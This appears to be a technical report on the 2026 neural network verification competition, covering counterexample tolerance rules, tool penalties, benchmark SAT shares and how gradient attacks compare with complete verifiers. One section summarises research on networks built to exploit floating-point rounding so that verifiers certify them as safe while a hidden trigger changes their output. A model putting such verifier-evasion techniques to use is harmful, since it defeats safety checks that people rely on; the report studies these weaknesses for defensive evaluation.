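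Recomputing the outputs did not remove every disagreement. In *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report*, a November 2025 message to the competition's mailing list, Wu (2025) reported that some inputs broke the property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers decided to publish two sets of results, one that accepted only exact violations and one that allowed a small tolerance. The only difference in the rankings was that NNV and nnenum, fifth and sixth of the seven tools, swapped positions. The affected inputs were apparently too few, or too evenly spread among the leading tools, to change the order at the top.

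Earlier competitions had accepted violations within a fixed tolerance. Ladner and colleagues object that this changes the problem the verifier has to solve. Suppose the example network's permitted range ends at 0.857. The smallest margin is then 0.0005, so the correct verdict is UNSAT. If the organisers allowed inputs to exceed their limits by 0.001, a tool could return x = 0.858, where the margin is −0.003, and receive credit for a SAT verdict, so both SAT and UNSAT would count as correct.

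### The 2026 rule

For 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on inputs. They ran each returned input with fixed software (ONNX Runtime 1.26.0, ONNX 1.21.0 and Python 3.12) on a CPU and compared the outputs with the original property. An input that breaks the property exactly is "correct". An input that lies within the permitted set but breaks the property only if the outputs are allowed an error of up to 10⁻⁴ is "correct with tolerance". It earns the full 10 points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise another tool's UNSAT answer. Any other input is incorrect and loses the tool 150 points.

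Applied to the example network, with a permitted range from −1 to 1, the rule gives:

| Returned input | Margin | Classification | Points | Can refute an UNSAT answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | Correct | 10 | Yes |
| 0.85714 | 0.00001 | Correct with tolerance | 10 | No |
| 0.857 | 0.0005 | Incorrect | −150 | No |

The solver's own answer, 6/7, is correct if the network runs in single precision and correct with tolerance if it runs in double precision. Both results earn full points, so a tool can return an input on the edge without losing points as long as it writes out enough digits.

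The size of the violation doesn't matter for the first category. If the permitted range ended at 0.85715, the worst margin would be −0.000025, a quarter of the tolerance. That input would still be correct and would still refute a tool's UNSAT result, because the reference run would give a negative margin.

The tolerance is an absolute number, so its effect depends on the scale of the outputs. Dividing the example network's output by ten does not change the sign of the margin or the property, but it reduces the margin at 0.857 to 0.00005. Returning the same input would then earn 10 points instead of losing 150. For outputs above 1,024, neighbouring single-precision numbers are more than 10⁻⁴ apart, so the tolerance is smaller than one rounding step.

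Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so it can differ from the exact arithmetic that many verifiers assume, and inputs very close to the edge can still change category. Fixing the software makes the outcome reproducible, but the outcome still depends on that software. The hardware can also vary, because the check runs on the CPU of the machine type that each team chose. In principle, two teams could submit the same input and get different classifications.

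### Returning a clearer violation

A verifier can avoid most of these problems by minimising the margin, which gives x = 1 in the example. Another option is to ask for m ≤ −0.001 instead of m ≤ 0, which moves the edge to about 0.8574 and leaves room for rounding. However, an UNSAT answer to this stricter question doesn't prove the original property. If the permitted range ended at 0.8572, the worst margin would be −0.0002, which violates the property but doesn't satisfy m ≤ −0.001.

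A remedy that takes less computation is to take a gradient step from the solver's answer. At x = 6/7 the margin falls as x increases, so increasing x by 0.1 lowers the margin to −0.35.

For some properties, no clearer violation exists. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester built the SAT ReLU benchmark by encoding 100 logical formulas, half of which have a solution, as networks. A counterexample corresponds to a solution, so all its coordinates must be exactly 0 or 1. Any value in between makes one of the outputs positive, so the input is not a counterexample. A gradient attack that stops at 0.999 is close to the right corner but has not found a counterexample. Floating point can represent 0 and 1 exactly, so rounding the input to the corner produces one.

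### Penalties in 2026

Eight of the thirteen tools received penalties on the regular track. Ladner and colleagues count wrong verdicts and missing counterexamples together.

| Tool | Penalties | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on safeNLP, the rest on 16 other benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on safeNLP, 8 on SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 on safeNLP, 4 on three other benchmarks |
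| SuperSimple | 14 | SAT ReLU |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on a benchmark of distorted digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | A benchmark of image generators |
| CORA | 1 | SAT ReLU |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The creators of SoundnessBench planted hidden counterexamples in its networks, so a penalty there can mean that a tool "proved" a false property.

The other tools' results narrow down why a tool was penalised. If another tool proved the property, the penalised tool must have answered SAT without a valid input, because UNSAT would have been correct. All three of ACT's penalties on ACAS Xu were of this kind. If the property has a counterexample, the penalised tool either wrongly answered UNSAT or returned an input that failed the check.

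The organisers accepted none of Agate's counterexamples. Its author, David Shriver, attributes this partly to a last-minute bug in the code that prepared counterexamples for output, which he has since fixed. The ACAS Xu results fit this explanation, because all 46 of Agate's penalties there were on the 47 instances that have a counterexample, and none were on the 139 that other tools proved.

The bug in the output code cannot explain all of the penalties, though. On the image generators, Agate was penalised on 18 of 21 instances and α,β-CROWN proved eight of the 21, so at least five instances must be in both groups. The same reasoning gives at least eight such instances on a power-grid benchmark and at least one on a set of networks for computer systems. If those proofs are right, Agate reported at least 14 violations that did not exist, which the bug would not have caused. Agate's parser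 also lacked support for strict inequalities, but Shriver does not say whether this contributed.

The penalties also cancelled the points Agate earned for correct answers. It proved 85 properties on ACAS Xu, but its total there was −6,050 points, which the organisers counted as zero. Its overall score was also zero, despite 254 correct proofs.

The safeNLP benchmark contains 1,080 instances on two small networks that classify sentences represented by 30 numbers each. Each property requires that every point in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases gets the same class. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all the instances, with 662 SAT and 418 UNSAT. NeuralSAT correctly proved 390 of the UNSAT instances, so at most 28 of its 86 penalties can fall on the remaining UNSAT instances, and at least 58 must fall on instances with a counterexample.

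These totals do not show whether NeuralSAT wrongly answered UNSAT or returned inputs that narrowly failed the check. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT, so the stricter check is a plausible cause. For nnenum, the totals do not show whether the instances involved were SAT or UNSAT, since it left 83 SAT and 156 UNSAT instances without a correct answer.

Without the penalties, NeuralSAT would have scored 89.2 on safeNLP instead of zero. Its overall score would have been 1,814.7, just above PyRAT's 1,813.6, putting it third instead of fourth. The penalties cut nnenum's score on safeNLP from 77.9 to 2.9, but nnenum would have finished eleventh anyway.

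### One instance with two accepted answers

The new rule allows verifiers to give opposite answers on the same instance, as long as the counterexample depends on the tolerance. This appears to have happened on an adaptive cruise control benchmark. α,β-CROWN declared 34 of the 50 instances UNSAT and the other 16 SAT, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17 counterexamples. At least one of each tool's 17 must belong to an instance that α,β-CROWN declared UNSAT, yet none of the three tools received a penalty.

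The rule explains this if the extra counterexample was correct only with tolerance. An exact one would have cost α,β-CROWN 150 points.

This input probably decided the winner of the extended track, where α,β-CROWN scored 600 and Vibecheck 574. If the counterexample had been exact, α,β-CROWN would have had 340 points on the benchmark and Vibecheck 490. After rescaling, their totals would have been about 569 and 576, and Vibecheck would have won. The true verdict on the instance is uncertain, because the reference run, which found no exact violation, also rounds its results.

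### Rounding that hides real counterexamples

Rounding can also cause a verifier to declare UNSAT when the network does violate the property. This is harder to detect, because an UNSAT verdict comes with no input to run. Consider the network

p(x) = ReLU(x + 2 + W) − W − 0.5

with W = 100,000,000 and x between −1 and 1. In exact arithmetic, W cancels and p(x) = x + 1.5. The smallest margin is 0.5, so the property holds. In single precision, however, the numbers near W are 8 apart. The sum x + 2 + W is at most 3 above W, so it rounds back to W, and the network outputs −0.5 for every permitted input. Double precision has enough digits to give the right answer.

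A verifier that works in exact arithmetic would report that this network is safe, which is true of the formula but not of the program running in single precision. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce large numbers that cancel in this way, but someone could add them to make an unsafe network pass verification.

Jia and Rinard (2020) used this weakness against real verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*. For trained image classifiers, they looked for images that Tjeng and colleagues' mixed-integer verifier narrowly certified as robust, then found permitted changes to those images that altered the predicted class when the network ran. They also constructed networks that made an incomplete verifier give wrong answers.

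In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori and colleagues (2021) showed that an attacker can cause this failure deliberately by adding neurons that exploit rounding errors in the same mixed-integer verifier. The verifier certified the altered network as robust, but a hidden trigger in the input could change the network's prediction. A very small change to the weights defeated this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

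Some verifiers guard against rounding errors in their own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the true output in exact arithmetic always lies between them. PyRAT's developers, for example, claim this floating-point soundness when it runs on a CPU, though PyRAT used a machine with a graphics processor in 2026. ACT instead runs the network on sample inputs and tests whether the outputs fall within its calculated bounds, which can reveal an error but cannot prove that there are none.

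Neither technique fully solves the problem that p illustrates. Careful rounding in double precision gives p a lower bound of about 0.5, which is correct in exact arithmetic, but the single-precision network outputs −0.5. Szász and colleagues (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain what the deployed network computes. They built networks that detect the precision or order of operations in use and behave differently depending on it, and every verifier they tested was vulnerable to these attacks. They also argue that practically sound bounds are much harder to compute, because the verifier has to account for every way the deployed system might carry out its sums.

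The competition can catch a false proof only if another tool finds an exact counterexample. ACT declared UNSAT on all 200 instances of a vision transformer benchmark, in under two seconds each, whereas α,β-CROWN proved 123 within the 100-second limit. ACT received full marks because no tool found a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team, which created the benchmark, had removed the instances where a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded, and warns that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose unsound verifiers. ACT's 77 extra answers may all be right, but the competition's results cannot confirm them.

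## How often competition problems end in a counterexample

On the regular track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN returned a counterexample on 1,182 of 3,373 instances (35%) and proved the property on 1,982. Counterexamples therefore made up 37% of the instances it solved. It solved more instances than any other tool, so its counts are the best available estimate of how the problems divide between those with counterexamples and those with provable properties.

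### The 2026 count

More than half of those counterexamples (662) come from one benchmark, the sentence classifiers of safeNLP. Without safeNLP, 520 of 2,293 instances end in a counterexample, or about 23%. The competition's scoring weights all benchmarks equally, and averaging their shares the same way gives 28%. Half of the 24 benchmarks have a share of 19% or less.

The extended track holds the benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams voted to include. Its instances ended in counterexamples much more often, in 154 of 245 cases (63%), and α,β-CROWN solved all of them.

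The table gives the accepted verdicts that Ladner and colleagues report for α,β-CROWN. The last column gives the counterexamples that Kaulen and colleagues report for it on the same benchmark in 2025.

| Benchmark | Instances | SAT | UNSAT | SAT share | SAT in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Regular track** | | | | | |
| Traffic signs (networks with binary weights) | 45 | 36 | 0 | 80% | 43 of 45 |
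| SoundnessBench (planted counterexamples) | 60 | 45 | 14 | 75% | 50 of 50 |
| CORA (small image classifiers) | 180 | 127 | 25 | 71% | 131 of 180 |
| safeNLP (sentence classifiers) | 1,080 | 662 | 418 | 61% | 647 of 1,080 |
| cGAN (image generators) | 21 | 12 | 8 | 57% | 12 of 21 |
| Cersyve (safety certificates for controllers) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 50% | 6 of 12 |
| SAT ReLU (encoded logical formulas) | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% | 50 of 100 |
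| TLL (randomly generated networks) | 32 | 12 | 20 | 38% | 17 of 32 |
| Collins RUL (remaining life of aircraft parts) | 62 | 17 | 45 | 27% | 23 of 62 |
| ACAS Xu (collision avoidance) | 186 | 47 | 139 | 25% | 47 of 186 |
| ReluSplitter (older problems made harder) | 120 | 24 | 96 | 20% | 20 of 220 |
| Malbeware (malware classifiers) | 150 | 29 | 121 | 19% | 19 of 150 |
| TinyImageNet (image classifier) | 200 | 38 | 139 | 19% | 38 of 200 |
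| Challenging certified training (image classifiers) | 60 | 11 | 27 | 18% | – |
| CIFAR-100 (image classifiers) | 200 | 33 | 127 | 17% | 29 of 200 |
| LSNC (stability of a drone controller) | 80 | 12 | 68 | 15% | 12 of 80 |
| Distribution shift (sheared digits) | 72 | 8 | 64 | 11% | 7 of 72 |
| ML4ACOPF (power grids) | 69 | 6 | 62 | 9% | 5 of 69 |
| MetaRoom (small camera movements) | 100 | 6 | 93 | 6% | 5 of 100 |
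| LinearizeNN (aircraft taxiing) | 60 | 1 | 59 | 2% | 1 of 60 |
| NN4Sys (computer systems) | 194 | 0 | 194 | 0% | 0 of 194 |
| ViT (vision transformers) | 200 | 0 | 123 | 0% | 0 of 200 |
| YOLO (object detection) | 72 | 0 | 66 | 0% | 0 of 72 |
| VGGNet16 (large image classifier) | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0% | 1 of 18 |
| **Extended track** | | | | | |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | – |
| Smart turn | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | – |
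| Collins Aerospace | 6 | 6 | 0 | 100% | 6 of 6 |
| CCTSDB | 39 | 28 | 11 | 72% | 28 of 39 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 50 | 16 | 34 | 32% | – |
| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | 50 | 4 | 46 | 8% | – |

α,β-CROWN has no accepted verdict on 209 regular instances. If all of them had counterexamples, the true share would be 41% instead of 35%. It is probably near the lower figure, because 77 of the 209 are ViT instances, and the proposers of that benchmark had already removed the ones on which a strong PGD attack succeeded.

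On the traffic-sign benchmark, counterexamples make up 100% of solved instances because no tool has proved any of the properties. This share can mislead because it reflects the verifiers' trouble with binary networks as much as the networks themselves. The properties in the nine instances that α,β-CROWN left open could be true or false.

Across the whole track, counterexamples also make up a larger share of the instances that weaker verifiers solve. The share is 37% for α,β-CROWN, 48% for NNV, and 62% for n2v, NNV's new successor in Python. n2v found 88% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 32% as many proofs. A user who ran only n2v might conclude that most of the solved problems were violations.

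### What determines the shares

Whoever proposes a benchmark chooses its networks, properties and time limits, and the organisers cap its total running time, nominally at six hours. Several of these choices largely determine the share of SAT problems before any verifier runs.

Enlarging the set of permitted inputs can add counterexamples but never remove one. The traffic-sign benchmark has three images for each of three networks and tests every image at distances 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15. Any counterexample within distance 1 also counts for the other four, so one fragile image can produce five SAT verdicts. In 2025, α,β-CROWN left only two of the 45 instances open, which means that at least seven of the nine images had a counterexample at distance 1.

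Other benchmarks have few counterexamples. MetaRoom moves a camera by as little as a hundredth of a millimetre or turns it by 0.00025 degrees, and 93 of its 100 properties hold. LinearizeNN compares a taxiing controller with a linear approximation of the same controller, plus a margin for the approximation error. Such a property should usually hold, and it failed on one instance in 60.

The ML4ACOPF proposers adjusted the permitted change and the violation threshold until a simple PGD attack could no longer easily find a counterexample. α,β-CROWN still found six counterexamples, but the 9% share reflects that adjustment more than the quality of the power-grid networks.

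The ViT proposers removed the images on which their PGD attack succeeded and those that a CROWN-style bound could easily verify, then sampled 100 of the rest for each network. The remaining problems are hard, and few, if any, have counterexamples.

The same team removed the easy proofs from CIFAR-100 but kept some images with adversarial examples, about 18% of the benchmark, to expose verifiers that wrongly declare UNSAT. α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 33 of the 200 instances and for 38 on TinyImageNet, which went through a similar procedure, so both shares are close to 18%. These shares reflect how the proposers chose the instances, and would have been lower if they had kept the easy proofs.

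Keeping some violations in the CIFAR-100 benchmark made it possible to challenge a verifier's answers. In 2025, NNV reported UNSAT on 190 of the 200 instances, far more than any other tool, and kept full credit under the organisers' exact check of counterexamples. When the organisers allowed an error of one millionth in that check, 19 of those answers became penalties and NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 100 to zero. If the proposers had filtered out every violation, nothing in the results would have contradicted NNV. The ViT benchmark has no such safeguard. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou passed the ViT problems to Gurobi, which could report that no solution existed where one was expected. The α,β-CROWN team found the fault.

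The "challenging certified training" benchmark samples instances by difficulty. Konstantin Kaulen sorted the results of his earlier run by how long α,β-CROWN took, then drew 12 instances that it solved within 10 seconds, 12 that took up to 100 seconds, 18 that took up to 1,000 seconds and 18 on which it timed out. This leaves out most of the quick verdicts, whether they were proofs or counterexamples.

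The design of some benchmarks fixes the share of SAT instances. In SAT ReLU, the share is 50% because half of the formulas have a solution. In SoundnessBench, planted violations also fix the share. ReluSplitter takes problems from older benchmarks and rewrites each network so that more of its ReLUs are unstable, without changing the function it computes. The rewritten problem is harder but has the same verdict as the original.

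Cersyve is also evenly split, with six of its 12 instances SAT. It provides a pre-trained and a fine-tuned safety certificate for each control task. The split is what we would expect if fine-tuning repaired every certificate, but the totals alone cannot confirm this.

The TLL benchmark uses randomly generated two-input networks, and its proposer, James Ferlez, states that his procedure favours violations. The property compares the network's single output with a random threshold, which should fall inside the range of the network's outputs about half the time. If the threshold is inside the range, some outputs lie on each side of it, so the property fails whichever way the inequality points. If it is outside, the property fails for only one direction of the inequality. About three quarters of the instances should therefore be SAT.

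The procedure should have produced about 24 counterexamples in 32 instances, but α,β-CROWN found 17 in 2025 and 12 in 2026, and it proved every remaining instance. The 2026 shortfall is much too large to be chance. The benchmark would give a split near one half if most thresholds fell outside the output range, so the generator may not behave quite as the description implies.

A verifier can stop at the first counterexample but has to finish a proof. On the first ACAS Xu instances, α,β-CROWN took less than half a second for each counterexample and between 1.5 and 2.5 seconds for each proof. A short time limit therefore cuts off more proofs than counterexamples, which raises the share of counterexamples among solved instances. The CORA team set limits of about 30 seconds per instance to reward fast verification. α,β-CROWN left 28 of the 180 CORA instances unsolved, and it found counterexamples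 for 84% of those it solved, or 71% of all instances. CORA's networks were also trained with three methods, only two of which aim at robustness, and networks trained in the ordinary way tend to have many violations.

### Comparing the years

From 2025 to 2026, the SAT share fell from 40% to 35% on the regular track and quadrupled on the extended track, but neither change means much.

| Year and track | Benchmarks | Instances | SAT | UNSAT | SAT share of all | SAT share of solved |
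|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 regular | 16 | 2,699 | 1,082 | 1,493 | 40% | 42% |
| 2025 extended | 9 | 749 | 115 | 491 | 15% | 19% |
| 2025 both | 25 | 3,448 | 1,197 | 1,984 | 35% | 38% |
| 2026 regular | 24 | 3,373 | 1,182 | 1,982 | 35% | 37% |
| 2026 extended | 6 | 245 | 154 | 91 | 63% | 63% |
| 2026 both | 30 | 3,618 | 1,336 | 2,073 | 37% | 39% |

(The instance totals for 2025 follow from the percentages of instances that Kaulen and colleagues list as solved.)

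The main cause is that benchmarks moved between the tracks. Seven of the nine benchmarks on the extended track in 2025 moved to the regular track in 2026, including ViT, YOLO and VGGNet16, which have almost no violations. In 2026 those seven had 78 counterexamples in 604 instances, or 13%. The 16 benchmarks that were on the regular track in both years had 1,093 counterexamples in 2,709 instances, or 40%, the same share as the year before. The extended track lost its low-violation benchmarks and gained four new ones, including two in which every instance ended in a counterexample.

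Some benchmarks also change their instances from year to year. ACAS Xu is fixed and had 47 counterexamples in both years. Collins RUL draws its properties around randomly chosen test points, and its count went from 23 to 17 out of 62. Malbeware went from 19 to 29 out of 150. Differences of this size are weak evidence about whether networks or verifiers have improved.

The rules for counting a counterexample also changed, which affected far more answers than is apparent from the final rankings. In 2025, SobolBox received credit for 795 UNSAT answers on safeNLP under the exact check. α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 instances, proving 433 and reporting counterexamples for the other 647. At least 362 of those counterexamples were therefore on instances that SobolBox had called UNSAT without a penalty. SobolBox would have lost the points for those instances if any tool had found an exact counterexample.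 When the organisers allowed an error of one millionth, SobolBox's penalties across the regular track rose from 55 to 437. α,β-CROWN's total of 1,082 counterexamples was the same under both checks, so it includes hundreds of inputs that broke the property only within the tolerance.

Under the stricter 2026 rule, α,β-CROWN's share on safeNLP barely changed, from 60% to 61%. This suggests that most of the boxes with a reported violation in 2025 did contain one or came very close. The evidence is not conclusive because the 2026 totals also include counterexamples that relied on that year's output tolerance.

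Results from competitions before 2025 are even harder to compare with these. Brix and colleagues' report covers 12 regular and 8 extended benchmarks, and 2024 was the first year with two tracks, so earlier totals cover a differently chosen set of problems. 2024 was also the first year without a bonus for speed, and the organisers had already raised the penalty for a wrong answer after 2022. These scoring changes affect how long a tool should keep searching and how confident its developers need to be before it answers, but not which properties have counterexamples.

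### Why the share is not a fault rate

The 35% is a share of instances, not the chance that a deployed network has a fault. Instances are spread very unevenly over networks, and the two small classifiers in safeNLP account for 56% of all the counterexamples on the regular track.

Those counterexamples are also points in a box around a sentence and its paraphrases, rather than sentences themselves. Most points in such a box match none of the paraphrases, and perhaps no sentence at all. A counterexample therefore shows that the classifier does not assign the same class throughout the box, which is useful to know when training it, but not that anyone could type a message it gets wrong.

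The 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu probably include the 35 acceptable violations of property 2 from the 2017 experiment. That would leave at most 12 that might matter to an engineer, and one of those is the known disagreement with the lookup table.

Many of the other networks exist only to test verifiers. Removing SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench along with safeNLP leaves 2,133 instances, of which 425 (20%) have counterexamples. Benchmarks based on real applications also often use simplified networks. The ViT models have fewer layers and attention heads than usual, the YOLO detector has a much smaller backbone than the original, and the NN4Sys team replaced a tree of networks with a single one because verifiers could not handle the switch between them.

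The share of problems that end in a counterexample can also understate how fragile a network is. Filtering removes the violations that are easiest to find, and a proof covers only the inputs the problem permits. The 93 proofs on MetaRoom, for example, do not cover a camera that moves by a centimetre.

Measuring a fault rate would require one network, one property and inputs drawn as they would occur in use. The closest example in the competition's material is Kaulen's run on six image classifiers, where α,β-CROWN should have found counterexamples for between 10% and 22% of the images. Those percentages still depend on how much change to each image is permitted.

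## Gradient attacks and complete verifiers on the same problems

Most leading verifiers run an attack as part of their search, so their totals don't show how many counterexamples an attack alone would have missed. That number can be estimated for the 2026 competition because one entry, SuperSimple, finds counterexamples with PGD alone. Kaulen and colleagues list no comparable entry for 2025.

### A baseline that only attacks

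Konstantin Kaulen wrote SuperSimple as a deliberately minimal tool. Its bounds can only produce proofs, so every counterexample it returns comes from PGD. Kaulen wanted to measure how many competition problems a non-expert could solve with simple methods on modest hardware, and to identify benchmarks that have become too easy to distinguish the better tools.

SuperSimple found 1,007 counterexamples on the regular track, the sixth-highest total among the thirteen tools. NeuralSAT, which finished fourth overall, found 998, although penalties on safeNLP lowered its count.

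The table gives the counterexamples that Ladner and colleagues credit to four tools, on every regular benchmark where α,β-CROWN found any. A dash means the tool has no results on that benchmark. n2v is a verifier that includes a PGD search, and SobolBox samples inputs and treats the network as a black box.

| Benchmark | α,β-CROWN | SuperSimple | n2v | SobolBox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 662 | 662 | 644 | 203 |
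| CORA | 127 | 126 | 126 | – |
| SAT ReLU | 50 | 34 | 50 | 49 |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 38 | 38 | 42 |
| SoundnessBench | 45 | 0 | 14 | – |
| TinyImageNet | 38 | 35 | 35 | – |
| Traffic signs | 36 | – | – | – |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 33 | 32 | – |
| Malbeware | 29 | 29 | 20 | – |
| ReluSplitter | 24 | 24 | 24 | – |
| Collins RUL | 17 | – | 17 | 17 |
| cGAN | 12 | – | 6 | 10 |
| LSNC | 12 | – | – | – |
| TLL | 12 | – | 12 | 12 |
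| Challenging certified training | 11 | 11 | 4 | – |
| Distribution shift | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Cersyve | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| MetaRoom | 6 | – | 5 | 4 |
| ML4ACOPF | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| LinearizeNN | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **1,182** | **1,007** | **1,045** | **355** |

On the 16 regular benchmarks where SuperSimple has results, it found 1,007 counterexamples and α,β-CROWN found 1,087. Two of the 16 have no known counterexamples. SAT ReLU and SoundnessBench, the two benchmarks built to test verifiers, account for 61 of the difference of 80. Without them, SuperSimple found 973 and α,β-CROWN found 992, so PGD alone found 98% as many. The remaining difference of 19 consists of nine counterexamples on ACAS Xu, six on ML4ACOPF, three on TinyImageNet and one on CORA.

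safeNLP dominates these totals. PGD found a violation in all 662 of its fragile boxes, even though the benchmark's creators had trained the two networks against PGD attacks on boxes of this kind. Leaving safeNLP out as well gives 311 against 330, or 94%.

The choice of problems can also help or hurt attacks in the comparison. If the α,β-CROWN team used an attack to identify the fragile images it kept in CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, PGD should succeed on most of them. The ML4ACOPF problems were tuned to resist a simple PGD attack, so SuperSimple's zero there is weak evidence about power-grid networks in general.

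Kaulen entered SuperSimple in every benchmark, but it has no results on six regular benchmarks that contain counterexamples. The cause is probably technical on at least some of them, because n2v found all 17 counterexamples on Collins RUL and all 12 on TLL, most likely with a similar attack. SuperSimple also has no results on the extended track, where four of the six benchmarks use only the new version of the property format.

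### Counterexamples that came before any splitting

α,β-CROWN also attacks first by default, and its running times suggest how often that attack was enough. A proof needs at least one full calculation of the bounds. If the verifier returned a counterexample sooner than its quickest proof on the same benchmark, it had probably not got as far as splitting cases.

| Benchmark | Counterexamples | Slowest counterexample | Quickest proof |
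|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 127 | 0.30 s | about 1.1 s |
| ACAS Xu | 47 | 0.51 s | about 0.3 s |
| CIFAR-100 | 33 | 1.22 s | about 2.4 s |
| Collins RUL | 17 | 0.44 s | about 0.9 s |
| Cersyve | 6 | 0.21 s | about 1.0 s |

On every benchmark in the table except ACAS Xu, all the counterexamples (183 in total) came sooner than the quickest proof. On ACAS Xu, some proofs took about 0.3 seconds, presumably because the first bounds settled them without splitting, and the others took 1.4 seconds or more. All 47 counterexamples there came within 0.51 seconds, so α,β-CROWN probably found them without splitting too.

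On the sheared digits of the distribution-shift benchmark, α,β-CROWN probably reversed the order and computed bounds before attacking, since most proofs took about 0.4 seconds and several counterexamples took 0.8 to 0.9. PGD would still have been enough to find the counterexamples, since SuperSimple found all eight.

These times suggest that the ten counterexamples SuperSimple missed on ACAS Xu and CORA reflect a difference between two attacks, not an advantage of proof methods. The difference probably comes from SuperSimple's settings. Its quickest proofs on ACAS Xu took about 6.5 seconds, and α,β-CROWN's times suggest that computing the first bounds takes only a small part of that. The failed attack probably took the rest, so SuperSimple seems to have stopped its attack after roughly six seconds, although the time limit was 116 seconds.

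n2v also found 38 of the 47 counterexamples on ACAS Xu, but its 38 include at least three that SuperSimple missed. SobolBox found at least four of the nine that SuperSimple missed. Longer runs from more starting points would probably have closed much of the gap.

Katz and colleagues' 2017 experiment timed out on property 7 of the original ACAS Xu set, which forbids strong turns when the vertical separation is large. If the competition lists its instances in the order of the properties, as the verdicts suggest, property 7 is one of the nine and is false. α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds, while SuperSimple, n2v and SobolBox all missed it.

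The certified-training benchmark is the clearest case of α,β-CROWN taking longer to find counterexamples. It took between 1.9 and 56 seconds to find each of the 11, long enough for some splitting. SuperSimple found the same 11 without a graphics processor. It took less than two seconds on each of the two images that took α,β-CROWN longest (39 and 56 seconds).

Vibecheck also found 11 counterexamples on this benchmark. It missed one that SuperSimple found in under three seconds, but in 4.2 seconds it found one that no other tool found. At least 12 of the 60 problems therefore have a counterexample, and neither PGD nor either of the two strongest verifiers found all 12.

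### Sampling without gradients

SobolBox, by Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar, first runs the network on a Sobol sequence, a set of points that covers a box more evenly than random points do. It stops if any point violates the property. Otherwise it picks promising regions around the highest and lowest outputs and searches them with particle swarm optimisation, which moves a group of points towards the best positions found so far, and with a local optimiser that refines single points. It then searches near the resulting optima for violations.

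On ACAS Xu, SobolBox found 42 counterexamples, each in less than half a second, while PGD found 38. SobolBox took more than a minute when it ran a full search and answered UNSAT, so its first sampling pass seems to have found all 42.

On ACAS Xu, NNV returned all 47 counterexamples in 7.2 to 8.3 seconds each, while its proofs took more than 17 seconds. The narrow range suggests that NNV found all of them, including the nine that SuperSimple missed, in the simulation it runs before attempting a proof.

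Sampling becomes much less effective as the number of inputs grows. Suppose a network violates its property only when every input is in the upper half of its range. A random point is then a counterexample one time in 32 with five inputs, but only about one time in a billion with 30. A gradient still gives a direction in which to move every input. This may explain why SobolBox found only 203 of the 662 counterexamples on safeNLP, whose networks have 30 inputs. The time limit probably contributed, because each safeNLP instance has a 20-second limit and SobolBox's full search on ACAS Xu took over a minute.

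The number of inputs that can vary matters more than the total number of inputs. The Collins RUL networks have 400 to 800 inputs, but the robustness properties let only 2 to 16 of them vary, and SobolBox found all 17 counterexamples.

Sampling also has an advantage when the counterexample has a known form. SobolBox has a separate mode for problems with binary inputs, which rounds its samples to 0 or 1 and then searches among such points. It found 49 of the 50 counterexamples on SAT ReLU, while SuperSimple, which searches the continuous range between 0 and 1, found 34.

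A failed search for a counterexample is weaker evidence than a proof that none exists, as SobolBox's results on the cGAN image generators show. SobolBox answered all 21 instances, with ten correct counterexamples, nine UNSAT verdicts that the organisers accepted, and two answers that were penalised. α,β-CROWN, the winning verifier, found 12 counterexamples, so SobolBox was probably penalised for declaring UNSAT on two instances where its search had missed a counterexample. α,β-CROWN proved only eight instances UNSAT, so it did not prove at least one of the nine UNSAT verdicts that the organisers accepted.

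### How many counterexamples need more than a search

By a rough count from the competition's totals, search alone can explain 1,078 of α,β-CROWN's 1,182 counterexamples, or 91%. The count uses α,β-CROWN's own totals on ACAS Xu and CORA, because its answers came so quickly there, and the larger of SuperSimple's and SobolBox's totals on every other benchmark. It assumes that the tools found violations on the same instances, which must be true wherever α,β-CROWN settled every instance in the benchmark.

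Of the other 104, 45 are on SoundnessBench, 36 on traffic signs, 12 on LSNC and 11 across five other benchmarks. SoundnessBench was designed to contain counterexamples that PGD has trouble finding. Not all of the 104 are evidence for proof methods. For example, neither SuperSimple nor SobolBox has results on LSNC, but NNV found nine of the 12 there, possibly by simulation. The 104 is better read as an upper limit on what the verifier's other components contributed.

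### Networks with no useful gradient

The traffic-sign networks contain sign activations, which output +1 or −1 depending on the sign of their input. A sign function is flat everywhere except at the jump, so its gradient is zero. Take a network with one input x between −1 and 1 and the margin

m(x) = 0.5 − sign(x − 0.7)

The margin is 1.5 for x below 0.7 and −0.5 for x above it, so counterexamples make up 15% of the range. PGD cannot move from x = 0, because every step has length zero. It succeeds only if its random start is already a counterexample.

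There are two standard ways round this. An attack can assign the sign function a nonzero slope, as training methods for such networks do. With a slope of 1, the margin appears to fall as x increases, so PGD increases x until it passes 0.7. A verifier can use a relaxation instead. The input to the sign function, b = x − 0.7, ranges from −1.7 to 0.3, and the line 1 + 1.18b lies on or above the function over that range. Substituting the line gives a lower bound on the margin that falls as x increases. The bound is lowest at x = 1, which is a real counterexample.

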